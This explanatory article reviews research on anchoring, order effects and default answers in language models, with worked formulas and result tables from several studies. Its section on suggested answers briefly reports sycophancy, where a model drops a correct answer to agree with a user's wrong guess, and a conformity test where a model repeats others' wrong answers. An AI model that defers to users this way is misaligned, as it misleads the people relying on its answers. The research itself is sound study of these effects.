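# How language models resist anchoring, order effects and default answers

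## What anchoring, order effects and default answers are

A large language model is a program that answers questions by continuing text, and its answer can depend on irrelevant parts of the prompt. In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) asked six models 50 questions with and without an irrelevant number. One question was "What was the age of Mahatma Gandhi when he died?" In another version, the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 79" came first. Gandhi died at 78, and the slot machine result has no bearing on his age, so the answer should be the same in both versions. Across the 50 questions, the added numbers shifted the models' answers, mostly towards the number itself.

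A cue is a feature of the prompt that shifts the model's answer when it should not, either because it is irrelevant or because better evidence should outweigh it. The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can be a cue, as can a user's guess or familiar wording that triggers a ready-made reply. Much of the vocabulary comes from psychologists, who found similar effects in people decades earlier.

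### How a model's answer can move

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To continue a prompt, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of all the results:

P(y) = exp(s(y)) / Σ exp(s(y′))

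Here s(y) is the logit of token y, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Since the divisor is the same for every token, the difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, called the log-odds.

Owusu and Feldman applied the same function to whole answers. For the Gandhi question, they fixed nine candidate ages between 64 and 79. They averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in each candidate, so that longer answers would not score lower merely because of their length, then put the nine averages through softmax to get a probability for each age. The model's certainty is the highest of these nine probabilities on the plain question.

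The probabilities a model gives to candidate answers can shift without changing the answer it prints. Suppose a model gives 78 a probability of 0.50 and 79 a probability of 0.20 on the plain question. After the slot machine sentence, these become 0.40 and 0.30, and the other seven candidates keep theirs. The log-odds of 78 over 79 have fallen from about 0.92 to 0.29, but 78 is still the most probable answer. Owusu and Feldman summarise such shifts with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the candidates' probabilities. Here it is half of the sum of 0.10 and 0.10, or 0.10. The distance ranges from 0, when no probability changes, to 1, when all the probability moves to candidates that had none before.

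Training affects how far a model's answers move. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text, which produces a base model. Any later training is called post-training. It includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and suitable replies. Many models also write out their reasoning before the final answer, which is called chain of thought. The model uses this reasoning as input when it computes its answer, so the reasoning can change how likely each answer is. A thinking model is one trained to produce a long chain of thought before it answers.

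### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described anchoring in people. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

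The number on the wheel is an anchor, and anchoring is the tendency of later estimates to shift towards it. A common measure of its strength, the anchor index, divides the gap between the median estimates by the gap between the anchors. For the wheel of fortune, this is 20 divided by 55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

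Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, asked language models the United Nations question with the same two numbers and measured how the probabilities of the possible answers changed. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, distinguish two ways of presenting an anchor to a model. In the two-step procedure, which follows Tversky and Kahneman, the model first judges whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, is higher or lower than an anchor, such as 2,500, and then gives its own estimate. In the one-step procedure, an unrelated number appears before the question, as with the slot machine, and the model does not have to compare it with the quantity being estimated.

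### Order effects and suggested answers

An order effect, or position bias, is a change in a model's answer caused only by the position of an option or document in the prompt. For example, a model asked which of two essays is better might pick the first one, then pick the other when the user swaps them. Label bias is a preference for an option's letter, such as A, regardless of the text beside it. The two are easy to confuse because option A usually comes first.

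A model's preference for an option's letter or position can also distort a test of something else. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, presented anchoring questions in multiple-choice form. They averaged the results over 20 random orders of the options per question so that such a preference would not be mistaken for a pull towards the anchor.

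A suggested answer is a cue that comes from a person. For example, a model may say that the capital of Australia is Canberra, then switch to Sydney when the user adds "I think it's Sydney". This is usually called sycophancy. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) describes it as a tendency to align with what the user or experimenter seems to expect, and links it to preference optimisation, a form of post-training that rewards the kind of answer people rate highly.

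### Default answers

A default answer is the reply that a familiar pattern triggers most readily. Psychologists call this a prepotent response, and their standard demonstration is the Stroop task. Participants see colour words in coloured ink, such as RED in blue, and have to name the ink colour. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* that reading the word is the highly practised, automatic response, and that participants need cognitive control to override it and name the colour.

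The bat-and-ball problem creates the same kind of conflict in arithmetic. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The right answer is five cents, but ten cents comes to mind first. If the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Many people never notice that their first answer needs checking, whereas in the Stroop task they know what they should say but have trouble saying it.

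Language models also give default answers, as the car wash question shows. A user wants to get a car washed, the car wash is 50 metres away, and the user asks whether to drive or walk. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) quotes replies from Gemini and DeepSeek that recommend walking, which would leave the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) reports the same preference in six of seven models for a car wash 100 metres away. This default is hard to dislodge because a short distance is usually a good reason to walk.

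### Two accounts of anchoring in people

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, move towards a more sensible value and stop too early. In later versions of the account, people stop at the first value that seems acceptable, so someone who starts from 65 per cent stops at the upper edge of the plausible range, and someone who starts from 10 per cent stops at the lower edge.

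This explanation works for anchors that people recognise as wrong. Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), objected that anchoring also occurs with plausible anchors, which give people no reason to adjust. Their alternative is selective accessibility. People compare a quantity with an anchor by testing whether the two are equal, and this brings to mind knowledge that fits. Someone who considers whether 65 per cent could be right may recall that Africa is a huge continent with many countries. That knowledge then comes to mind most easily when the person makes an estimate, and it pulls the estimate up.

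Strack and Mussweiler tested the idea on 32 students with questions about the Brandenburg Gate and Cologne Cathedral. Some students judged whether the gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, and others compared it with 25 metres. They then estimated its height or its width. When both questions concerned the same dimension, estimates after the high and low anchors differed by 1.75 standard deviations. When the dimension changed, the gap was 0.24. If the number alone had caused the effect, changing the dimension should have made no difference.

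Later evidence has weakened both accounts. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, cites as direct support an experiment in which people compared the average price of a German car with 40,000 or 20,000 marks. They recognised words such as "Mercedes" faster after the high anchor and words such as "VW" faster after the low one. An atlas of replications, FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*, lists one attempt to repeat the work behind that result. Harris and colleagues made the attempt in 2019, and it failed.

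Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) regard selective accessibility as already refuted, and in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* they tested its rival, insufficient adjustment. If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Four preregistered studies with 898 participants found no such effect. One of the four was a weaker test because participants with a time limit did not report feeling more hurried than those without one, although they finished in about half the time. The other three used different tasks and time limits and also found no effect.

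Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect* that both processes operate. They tracked eye movements because the two accounts can predict similar estimates. With an anchor on the screen, people's eyes jumped more often and spent less time on the relevant material, which the researchers interpret as a selective search. When anchors were further from the truth, people's pupils were wider and their answers slower, which the researchers interpret as the effort of adjusting. Eye movements and pupil size are indirect evidence, though, and the presence of an anchor had only a marginal effect on pupil size in one task and none in the other two.

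So similar estimates cannot show which process produced them, even in people, and they are weaker evidence still that a model shares a process with people. Huang and colleagues therefore compare the behaviour of models and people "without presuming an identical underlying cognitive process", and offer selective accessibility only as a partial analogy.

Bose adds a reason for caution that doesn't apply to most human participants, which is that models train on text describing the famous experiments and their results. In one of Bose's tests, modelled on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, several scripted participants gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the model answered. The model gpt-oss-120B never followed them when the prompt presented a routine task. It appeared to conform only when the prompt named the Asch experiment, giving their wrong answer in 83 per cent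 of those trials, sometimes after writing down the correct length.

### Resisting, being right and reasoning

A model resists a cue to the extent that its answer stays the same when we remove the cue or replace it with something neutral. The changed prompt is called the control prompt. Owusu and Feldman's control prompt leaves out the slot machine sentence. In the multiple-choice experiment, Owusu and colleagues kept the sentence but replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same token length. The second control is stricter, because an extra sentence might change the answer even without a number in it.

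A single answer therefore cannot show that a model resisted an anchor. If a model gives the correct answer, 78, after the slot machine stops on 79, it may have resisted the anchor, or the anchor may have moved its answer up from 77. A model that answers 70 with and without the anchor has resisted completely but is wrong both times. If its answer instead moves from 70 to 74, the anchor has influenced it and made it more accurate.

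Models give stable wrong answers often enough to matter. Owusu and Feldman found that models resisted anchors just as well when they were highly certain of a wrong answer as when they were highly certain of a right one. Once they took certainty into account, accuracy on the question without an anchor did not predict how far the answer would move. A stable answer therefore suggests that the model's probabilities were already concentrated, but it is little evidence that the answer is correct.

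Resistance is separate from reasoning. A model can resist an anchor without writing any reasoning, because one answer dominates its probabilities from the start, and it can reason at length and still be swayed by the anchor. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that more deliberation did not reduce anchoring in the models it covers, whereas Huang and colleagues found anchoring least often in two thinking models. If the definition of resistance included reasoning, experiments could not test whether reasoning helps.

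### When an anchor carries information

All this assumes that the anchor is irrelevant, like a number from a slot machine, which should get no weight. But many numbers that people see before making a judgement are relevant to it. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that people usually adjust from an anchor "when a relevant value is available", and called such shortcuts "usually effective". Mussweiler and colleagues describe a study in which estate agents valued a house after reading a booklet that included its listing price, and their valuations followed that price. But a listing price is normally evidence of what a house is worth. Suppose an agent would have said $70,000, the listing price is $83,900, and the two figures are independent and equally reliable. The best estimate is then their average, $76,950, and an agent who ignored the listing price would do worse.

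The two-step procedure falls somewhere between these cases. A person asked "Is it higher or lower than 2,500?" may reasonably suppose that the questioner chose a number near the answer, so Mussweiler and colleagues advise experimenters to tell participants that the anchors are random. Huang and colleagues gave their models no such notice, and the anchors in their two-step questions lay between half and twice the true value. They had also picked questions that models were unlikely to be able to answer. A model would have been right to treat those anchors as hints, so the two-step results are weaker evidence of bias than the one-step results.

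In Bose's anchoring test, gpt-oss-120B had a median anchor index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions. On questions about invented commodities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, meaning the model's answers were close to the anchor. Nobody can know the price of a commodity that does not exist, and the anchor was the only information in the prompt, so Bose concludes that the result fits a rational use of that information as well as it fits a bias. Bose has not yet run the test that could distinguish the two explanations. It would use quantities the model knows only partly, where a sensible estimate gives the anchor some weight and a biased one gives it too much.

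Other cues can also be evidence, such as a guess from a user who is a specialist, or the order of documents that a search engine has sorted by relevance. A model would be wrong to ignore such cues completely, so a fair test has to account for how much they justify changing the answer.

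## How far irrelevant numbers shift a model's estimates

Published measurements of anchoring in language models range from no shift to estimates that nearly copy the anchor. The results vary partly because the models differ and partly because studies use different questions, anchor wordings and scoring methods. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) kept these choices the same across 11 models by using SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions described in *An Empirical Study of the Anchoring Effect in LLMs*.

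### The two procedures step by step

In both procedures, the researchers first instruct the model to answer briefly, give a number, and never refuse to estimate. In the two-step procedure, they then ask whether a quantity, such as the number of Norwegian fjords, is above or below the anchor, and the model may reply only "Higher" or "Lower". Next, in the same conversation, they ask the model to estimate the quantity. They run this conversation 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one because the replies vary between runs.

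In the one-step procedure, the researchers put the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a single question, "What is the weight of a pelican (kg)?", and the model answers immediately. They collect 100 answers with the slot machine sentence and 100 without it, then pair them. In both procedures, a small language model extracts the number from each reply.

The one-step procedure uses the pelican question on its own as a control prompt. The two-step procedure compares a high anchor with a low one and has no control, so it can show that the two anchors led to different estimates, but not which of them moved the model away from the answer it would otherwise have given.

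### The anchor index and the relative error

For two-step questions, Huang and colleagues use a version of the anchor index that ignores the sign:

anchor index = | (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor) |

Suppose the median estimate is 24 after an anchor of 15 and 41 after an anchor of 49. The medians differ by 17 and the anchors by 34, so the index is 17/34, or 0.5.

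Suppose the same invented medians were reversed, with 41 after the anchor of 15 and 24 after the anchor of 49. The higher anchor would then go with the lower estimate, and a signed index would be −0.5. The SynAnchors index takes absolute values, so it would still be 0.5. The researchers chose absolute values because a few questions produced negative results, which would have offset positive ones in the average.

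For one-step questions they use the relative error, which they average over all the pairs:

relative error = mean of | (answer with anchor − answer without anchor) / answer without anchor |

If a model estimates the pelican's weight at 8 kg without the slot machine and 10 kg with it, the relative error for that pair is 0.25. It would also be 0.25 if the second answer were 6 kg, which is further from the anchor of 114. Despite its name, the measure compares the model's two answers with each other, not with the pelican's real weight.

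Random variation also raises the relative error. Suppose a model answers 8 kg half the time and 10 kg the other half, whatever the slot machine does. Half of its pairs would contain different answers, and its average relative error would be about 0.11 even though the anchor had no effect.

The researchers also use a t-test, which requires that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they observed less than 5% of the time. A two-step question counts as anchored if it passes this test and its index exceeds 0.4. A one-step question counts if it passes and its relative error exceeds 0.2. Neither measure records direction, so a question may count as anchored even when the estimates moved away from the anchor.

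### Results on SynAnchors

The set contains 60 two-step and 40 one-step questions, each group covering ten topics. People wrote a few seed questions, DeepSeek-R1 generated more in the same style, and people filtered them and looked up the true values. They favoured facts that a model was unlikely to have memorised, such as how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter rather than how tall it is.

The anchors in the two-step questions are fairly close to the true values. One question asks how much water the world's commercial avocado growers use each year. The true value is 6.9 billion cubic metres, and the anchors are 3.65 and 10.85 billion. The anchors in the one-step questions can be much further away and come from unrelated objects. For example, "The number of notifications on your phone: 514" precedes the Eiffel Tower question, whose answer is 15 cm. A few two-step questions have no true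 answer, such as how much the model would pay for a cinema ticket, so the researchers used a typical figure.

The table gives the average of each measure and the share of questions that counted as anchored. The numbers in the last column are derived from the percentages and do not appear in the paper.

| Model | Anchor index | Two-step questions anchored | Relative error | One-step questions anchored | All questions anchored | Questions counted |
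|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.500 | 50.0% | 0.540 | 61.1% | 60.5% | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 47.7% | 0.623 | 67.5% | 57.1% | 84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.606 | 63.0% | 0.230 | 34.2% | 51.1% | 92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.590 | 58.6% | 0.299 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 67 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.389 | 38.5% | 0.332 | 45.0% | 42.4% | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 43.3% | 0.233 | 35.0% | 40.0% | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 0.164 | 20.0% | 37.0% | 100 |
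| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 0.270 | 29.0% | 34.7% | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 0.114 | 12.8% | 27.3% | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 31.7% | 0.112 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 100 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 0.321 | 33.3% | 0.080 | 5.0% | 22.0% | 100 |

The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has the highest overall share, but this figure is almost no evidence about two-step anchoring. The researchers dropped any question with too few usable answers, and the small models often failed to give a number. The percentages for Qwen2.5-0.5B are possible only if two of the 60 two-step questions remained and one of those two showed anchoring. For Falcon3-7B, 26 two-step questions remained, and for Phi-3.5-mini, 29.

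The gap between weak and strong models is much wider in the one-step procedure than in the two-step procedure. In the one-step procedure, an unrelated number anchored Llama-3.2-1B on 27 of 40 questions and Qwen3 on two. In the two-step procedure, the six models that gave usable answers to all 60 questions shifted their estimates on 32% to 48% of them. One likely reason is that a stronger model can recognise a slot machine result as irrelevant, whereas a question about whether the answer is above or below 2,500 looks like a hint.

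The two thinking models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, have the lowest overall shares, and Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning reduces anchoring. But the difference from GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of thought, is small. In the two-step procedure, GPT-4o's answers shifted on 22 questions, Qwen3's on 20 and DeepSeek-R1's on 19. In the one-step procedure, DeepSeek-R1's answers shifted slightly more often than GPT-4o's. For cost reasons, the researchers collected only 30 answers per condition from Qwen3 on the two-step questions, so a real difference between conditions was less likely to be significant in the t-test. The models also differ in size and training, so the table cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

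### How the models compare with people

Huang and colleagues put the human anchor index at about 0.4 to 0.6 and conclude that most of the models anchor at least as strongly as people. Their averages only modestly support this conclusion, because six of the 11 models have an index of 0.4 or more, and four of those six gave unusable answers in the two-step procedure.

The result also depends on which human range we choose. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) gives the typical human range as 0.3 to 0.6, and by that standard ten of the 11 models anchor at least as strongly as people. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment, the best-known demonstration of anchoring in people, had an index of 0.36. That is within Vaccaro's range but below the SynAnchors threshold of 0.4, so it would not count as anchoring under SynAnchors.

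The calculation itself makes the comparison less secure. It ignores the sign of each question's index, which can only raise a model's average. For example, indices of 0.3 and −0.3 average 0 with their signs and 0.3 without them. The researchers also replaced any value above 1.0 with 1.0, which lowers the average. They discarded the highest and lowest 15% of answers, which leaves the median, and so the index, unchanged but narrows the spread of the answers and makes a given gap more likely to pass the t-test.

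The index also depends on the distance between the anchors, because the difference between the estimates is divided by it. With the avocado anchors, which are 7.2 billion cubic metres apart, a difference of 3.6 billion between the estimates gives an index of 0.5. If the anchors were ten times as far apart, the same difference would give 0.05. Jacowitz and Kahneman, who introduced the index in 1995, based their anchors on the spread of people's own guesses. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) adapts 20 of their questions for language models, with anchors at about the 15th and 85th percentiles. For example, the anchors for the highest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica are 15°F and 85°F. SynAnchors instead sets its anchors between half and twice the true value.

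Finally, a human experiment compares groups of people who know different things, while the 100 answers to a SynAnchors question all come from one model, so they are not equivalent to answers from 100 participants. A significant result means that the gap would probably recur for that model and that question. The human range therefore gives a rough idea of scale, but not a cutoff for deciding which models anchor like people.

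Vaccaro shows how much such choices can matter by comparing 2,430 versions of an anchoring test. The versions combined nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for handling outliers. The anchor indices ranged from below zero to above 1.0. A researcher could pick three models from different families and report consistent human-like anchoring, or pick other versions and report none. Vaccaro presents this as an illustration and draws no conclusion about how strongly models anchor overall.

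### Why an early study found no anchoring

Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) ran one of the first tests for anchoring in a language model. In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, they looked for five effects from psychology in GPT-3 and found all of them except anchoring. They could not replicate the anchoring that Jones and Steinhardt had reported in an earlier study.

Shaki and colleagues expected GPT-3 to simply output the correct answers to the usual questions, such as the number of countries in Africa. They therefore used a quantity it could only estimate, the length of a string of symbols such as "#" and "%". The prompt was unfinished computer code. One line set a variable to the anchor, and on the next GPT-3 had to fill in the length of a string of 40 to 60 characters. Low anchors were between 10 and 29, and high anchors between 71 and 90.

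The average estimate was 41.5 after a low anchor and 41.3 after a high one. In a version with two anchors, the averages were 41.1 after low anchors and 39.9 after high ones. Two further versions replaced the bare anchor with one or two other strings and their correct lengths. In these, estimates were clearly lower after high numbers, falling from 45.8 to 42.0 with one string and from 48.9 to 46.3 with two. The typical high and low anchors were about 61 apart, so even the largest of these reversals corresponds to an anchor index of only about −0.06.

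This test differs from SynAnchors in ways that could hide anchoring. The string was in the prompt, so GPT-3 had direct evidence of its length and did not have to recall a fact it only partly knew. It was also not asked to compare the length with the anchor. Shaki and colleagues recorded only the most probable answer to each prompt, which can hide a shift in the probabilities. In the last two versions, the "anchors" were worked examples of the task, not irrelevant numbers. The experiment did not vary these features separately, so we cannot tell which of them mattered. Its result holds for one model estimating string lengths and is weak evidence about questions of fact.

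Later researchers tested models on ordinary questions and decisions and found widespread anchoring. Lou and Sun (2024) reported in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* that biased hints shift models' answers, and Owusu and colleagues list similar findings in estimation, negotiation and decision-making.

### Setting a price

Some models' estimates do not shift in such tests. In *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025), five models chose the launch price of a new smartwatch after seeing a low or a high number, with 20 runs per model in each condition. The anchor index was 13.12% for GPT-4o and 5.67% for GPT-4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and Sonar each gave the same price in all 40 runs.

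The study treats the shift in GPT-4o as significant, although its index of 0.13 is far below the SynAnchors threshold. This 13% does not conflict with the 27% reported on SynAnchors, because 13% is the size of a shift and 27% is the share of questions that were anchored.

For the three models that never changed their price, one price was far more probable than the rest, but the anchor may still have shifted the probabilities. All 40 runs used the same smartwatch, so they don't show how these models would price anything else.

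### Negotiating a price

In a negotiation, the anchor is the other side's opening offer. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had one model sell an item and another buy it. They took 161 items, with descriptions and target prices, from a collection of bargaining dialogues and ran two negotiations per item in each condition. In the baseline condition, they gave neither side instructions about anchoring. In the anchoring condition, they told the seller to open above its target price. In a third condition, they also told the buyer that the seller would do this.

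The researchers scored the buyer's result as follows:

buyer's utility = (M − p) / (M − T)

Here p is the agreed price, T is the buyer's target and M is the highest price the buyer should accept. M is 70% of the way from T to the seller's target, and neither side is told its value. The utility is 1 if the buyer pays T, 0 if it pays M, and negative if it pays more than M.

For example, the seller of a flat wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530, so M was $2,244. In the baseline condition, the seller opened at $2,550 and they settled on $2,150, which gave the buyer a utility of 0.13. In the anchoring condition, the seller opened at $2,750, they settled on $2,450, and the buyer's utility was −0.29.

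On average, buyers did worse after a high opening offer in all four of the models that negotiated against a copy of themselves. The utility of GPT-4o buyers fell from −0.04 to −0.41, and that of Llama 3 buyers from 0.42 to −0.21. For GPT-4o, the agreed price rose by about a quarter of the distance between the two target prices. Buyers that knew about the tactic lost less, but still did worse than in the baseline condition. GPT-4o buyers also tended to report more satisfaction when they paid more. In 32 of the 50 pairs of negotiations that the researchers examined closely, these buyers gave higher ratings on a satisfaction questionnaire after a high opening offer. The researchers suggest that bringing a high price down looks like a success.

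To test the effect of reasoning, Takenami and colleagues kept the seller the same and replaced the buyer with a thinking model. Their measure of resistance is how far the buyer's utility falls from its own baseline, so a smaller fall means a stronger resistance:

| Buyer | Fall in utility, tactic unknown | Fall in utility, tactic known |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (thinking) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
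| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (thinking) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ, a model built from Qwen2.5, resisted the anchor better than Qwen2.5 whether or not it was told about the tactic. The model o1 resisted better than GPT-4o only when it was told. Otherwise, the high opening price moved both models equally. o1 still paid less because it bargained better in every condition, so a good price does not prove that a buyer resisted the anchor. In the anchoring condition, o1's utility was −0.19, against −0.41 for GPT-4o.

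The researchers also gave each agent a random personality, using adjectives for five traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism. None of the traits predicted how much a buyer lost to a high opening offer. Across six models, the correlations were between −0.09 and 0.10, and none was significant. Studies of people in settings other than negotiation have had mixed results on whether personality matters.

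The experiment doesn't show that anchoring caused the whole price increase. An opening offer, like a listing price, is evidence that deserves some weight. The instruction to open high may also have made the seller bargain harder in every later offer, whereas a slot machine sentence changes only the number.

### Newer models

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, autumn 2026) separated the effect of a number from the effect of its stated source. The test used 30 questions from SynAnchors and 20 that Jhang wrote. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. In one condition, the prompt said the number came from an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the answer was higher or lower. In another, the prompt attributed the same number to a "reliable reference source".

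Jhang calculates the anchor index from the logarithms of the estimates and anchors, so that doubling an estimate counts as much as halving it. The index keeps its sign. The table shows each model's average index, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column shows the share of 20 preliminary estimates, made without an anchor, that were already correct.

| Model | Random number | "Reliable" number | Already known |
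|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning setting | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning setting | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) | 80% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) | 40% |
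| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) | 15% |

Random numbers barely shifted the estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. The intervals for their anchoring indices end well below the human range, even if we take its lower limit as 0.3. These models knew many of the answers, which makes the numbers easier to resist. But knowledge cannot fully explain the resistance of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, because the same numbers shifted both models' estimates considerably when the prompt called the source reliable. GPT-6.1 Sol's index was 0.43 with that prompt, which means its estimates after the high number were about 1.4 times those after the low one.

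This supports the suspicion that part of the two-step effect on SynAnchors comes from models treating the anchor as a hint. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had indices of about 0.3 on SynAnchors, whose prompts give no source for the number. The comparison is indirect because the models and formulas differ. It is also reasonable for a model to move its estimate towards a number from a source described as reliable, even though the source in this experiment was always wrong.

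The results for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B are too uncertain to interpret, because their intervals include both no anchoring and very strong anchoring. Bose found a median of 0 for gpt-oss-120b on known facts, which is a steadier measure because a few extreme answers have little effect on a median but can greatly change an average like Jhang's. Bose did find such answers on questions about invented quantities, where 3% to 4% of estimates were many orders of magnitude above a very small anchor.

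Anchoring still appears in at least one recent test. *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, published in October 2026, covers seven models and several biases, and anchoring was the only bias that shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's. However, it used only five anchoring questions, so it is weak evidence of how often the effect occurs.

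## Why some answers resist an anchor

The same kind of irrelevant number can shift one of a model's answers a long way and barely affect another. Much of the difference depends on how strongly the model favoured a single answer before it saw the number. Owusu and Feldman studied this in six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a distilled model from each of the Llama and Qwen families. Developers had trained the distilled models to imitate the output of the thinking model DeepSeek-R1.

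### Certainty and the size of the shift

The 50 questions, each with a low and a high anchor, came from a collection of anchoring experiments on people. Each model answered each question without an anchor, after a sentence about a slot machine that included the low anchor, and after one that included the high anchor. Six models, 50 questions and two anchors gave 600 shifts to analyse.

The researchers measured each shift as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the nine candidates' probabilities. Suppose, in an invented example with only three candidates, that a model gives Gandhi's age at death as 78 with probability 0.40, 70 with probability 0.30 and 79 with probability 0.30. After "The slot machine stopped on 79", the probabilities become 0.26, 0.20 and 0.54. The changes are 0.14, 0.10 and 0.24, which add up to 0.48, so the distance is 0.24. This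 means 24% of the probability has moved from 78 and 70 to 79.

The model's certainty in this example is 0.40, the highest probability it gives any age on the control prompt. Its accuracy depends on its average estimate, which weights each age by its probability. Here the average is 75.9, which is 2.1 years below the true age. Owusu and Feldman express this error as a fraction of the true value to compare questions with different units.

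In a regression on all 600 shifts, certainty had a coefficient of −0.037, meaning the distance was 0.037 smaller on average when certainty was one standard deviation higher. The coefficient was −0.052 in an analysis that allowed for general differences between models and between questions. Accuracy made no detectable difference in either analysis. The main results also held when the researchers expanded the set to 99 questions.

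In one exception, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, larger errors went with larger shifts even after the regression accounted for certainty. The pooled result does not rule out a link between accuracy and resistance in individual models, but certainty predicted resistance much more consistently.

### What post-training changes

Certainty hardly predicted the shift for the two base models together. Their coefficient was −0.012, which could easily be chance. The link was much steeper after post-training, with coefficients of about −0.084 for the instruction-tuned models and −0.066 for the distilled ones.

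Separate regressions for each model give a less tidy result:

| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.055 | −0.053 | −0.066 |
| Qwen | −0.023 | −0.084 | −0.017 |

Instruction tuning barely changed the coefficient in the Llama family but made it nearly four times as large in the Qwen family. The link is weakest in the distilled Qwen model. That model descends from a version of Qwen that specialises in mathematics, so it differs from the other two Qwen models in more than its post-training. The coefficients are only roughly comparable, because each uses that model's own standard deviation of certainty.

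When Owusu and Feldman analyse the two base models separately, both show some link, though Qwen's is only marginally significant. The researchers suggest that the link disappears in the pooled data because the models' certainty scales do not match. A certainty of 0.5 might mean a firm answer in one base model and a loose one in the other. Post-training may therefore make certainty easier to compare across models without always strengthening the link within a model.

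### High and low anchors

High anchors shifted the probabilities more than low anchors at almost every level of certainty and in nearly all the models. The gap was widest at medium certainty. However, total variation distance doesn't show the direction of a shift, so a large distance could mean that the probabilities moved strongly towards the anchor or just that they were unstable.

The researchers therefore checked whether the average estimate moved towards the anchor. In the base models, it did so on at least 92% of questions for both high and low anchors. In the instruction-tuned models, high anchors raised the estimate on 78% to 86% of questions, but low anchors lowered it on only 64% in Llama and 50% in Qwen. Chance alone would produce 50%, so Qwen's shifts after low anchors are poor evidence of anchoring.

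The multiple-choice experiment by Owusu and colleagues used a stricter control prompt, which kept the slot machine sentence and replaced only the number. The table shows how often the average estimate moved towards the anchor in the four models that both studies tested.

| Model | Low anchor, control without sentence | High anchor, control without sentence | Low anchor, control with sentence | High anchor, control with sentence |
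|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 92% | 98% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64% | 78% | 92% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 96% | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50% | 86% | 75% | 82% |

With the stricter control, the figure for low anchors is higher in all four models and the figure for high anchors is lower. We would expect this pattern if the slot machine sentence itself tended to raise estimates. If the control prompt omitted the sentence, that effect would hide some of the pull of a low anchor and add to the apparent pull of a high one. The two studies also differ in their questions and answer format, so the comparison cannot confirm this explanation.

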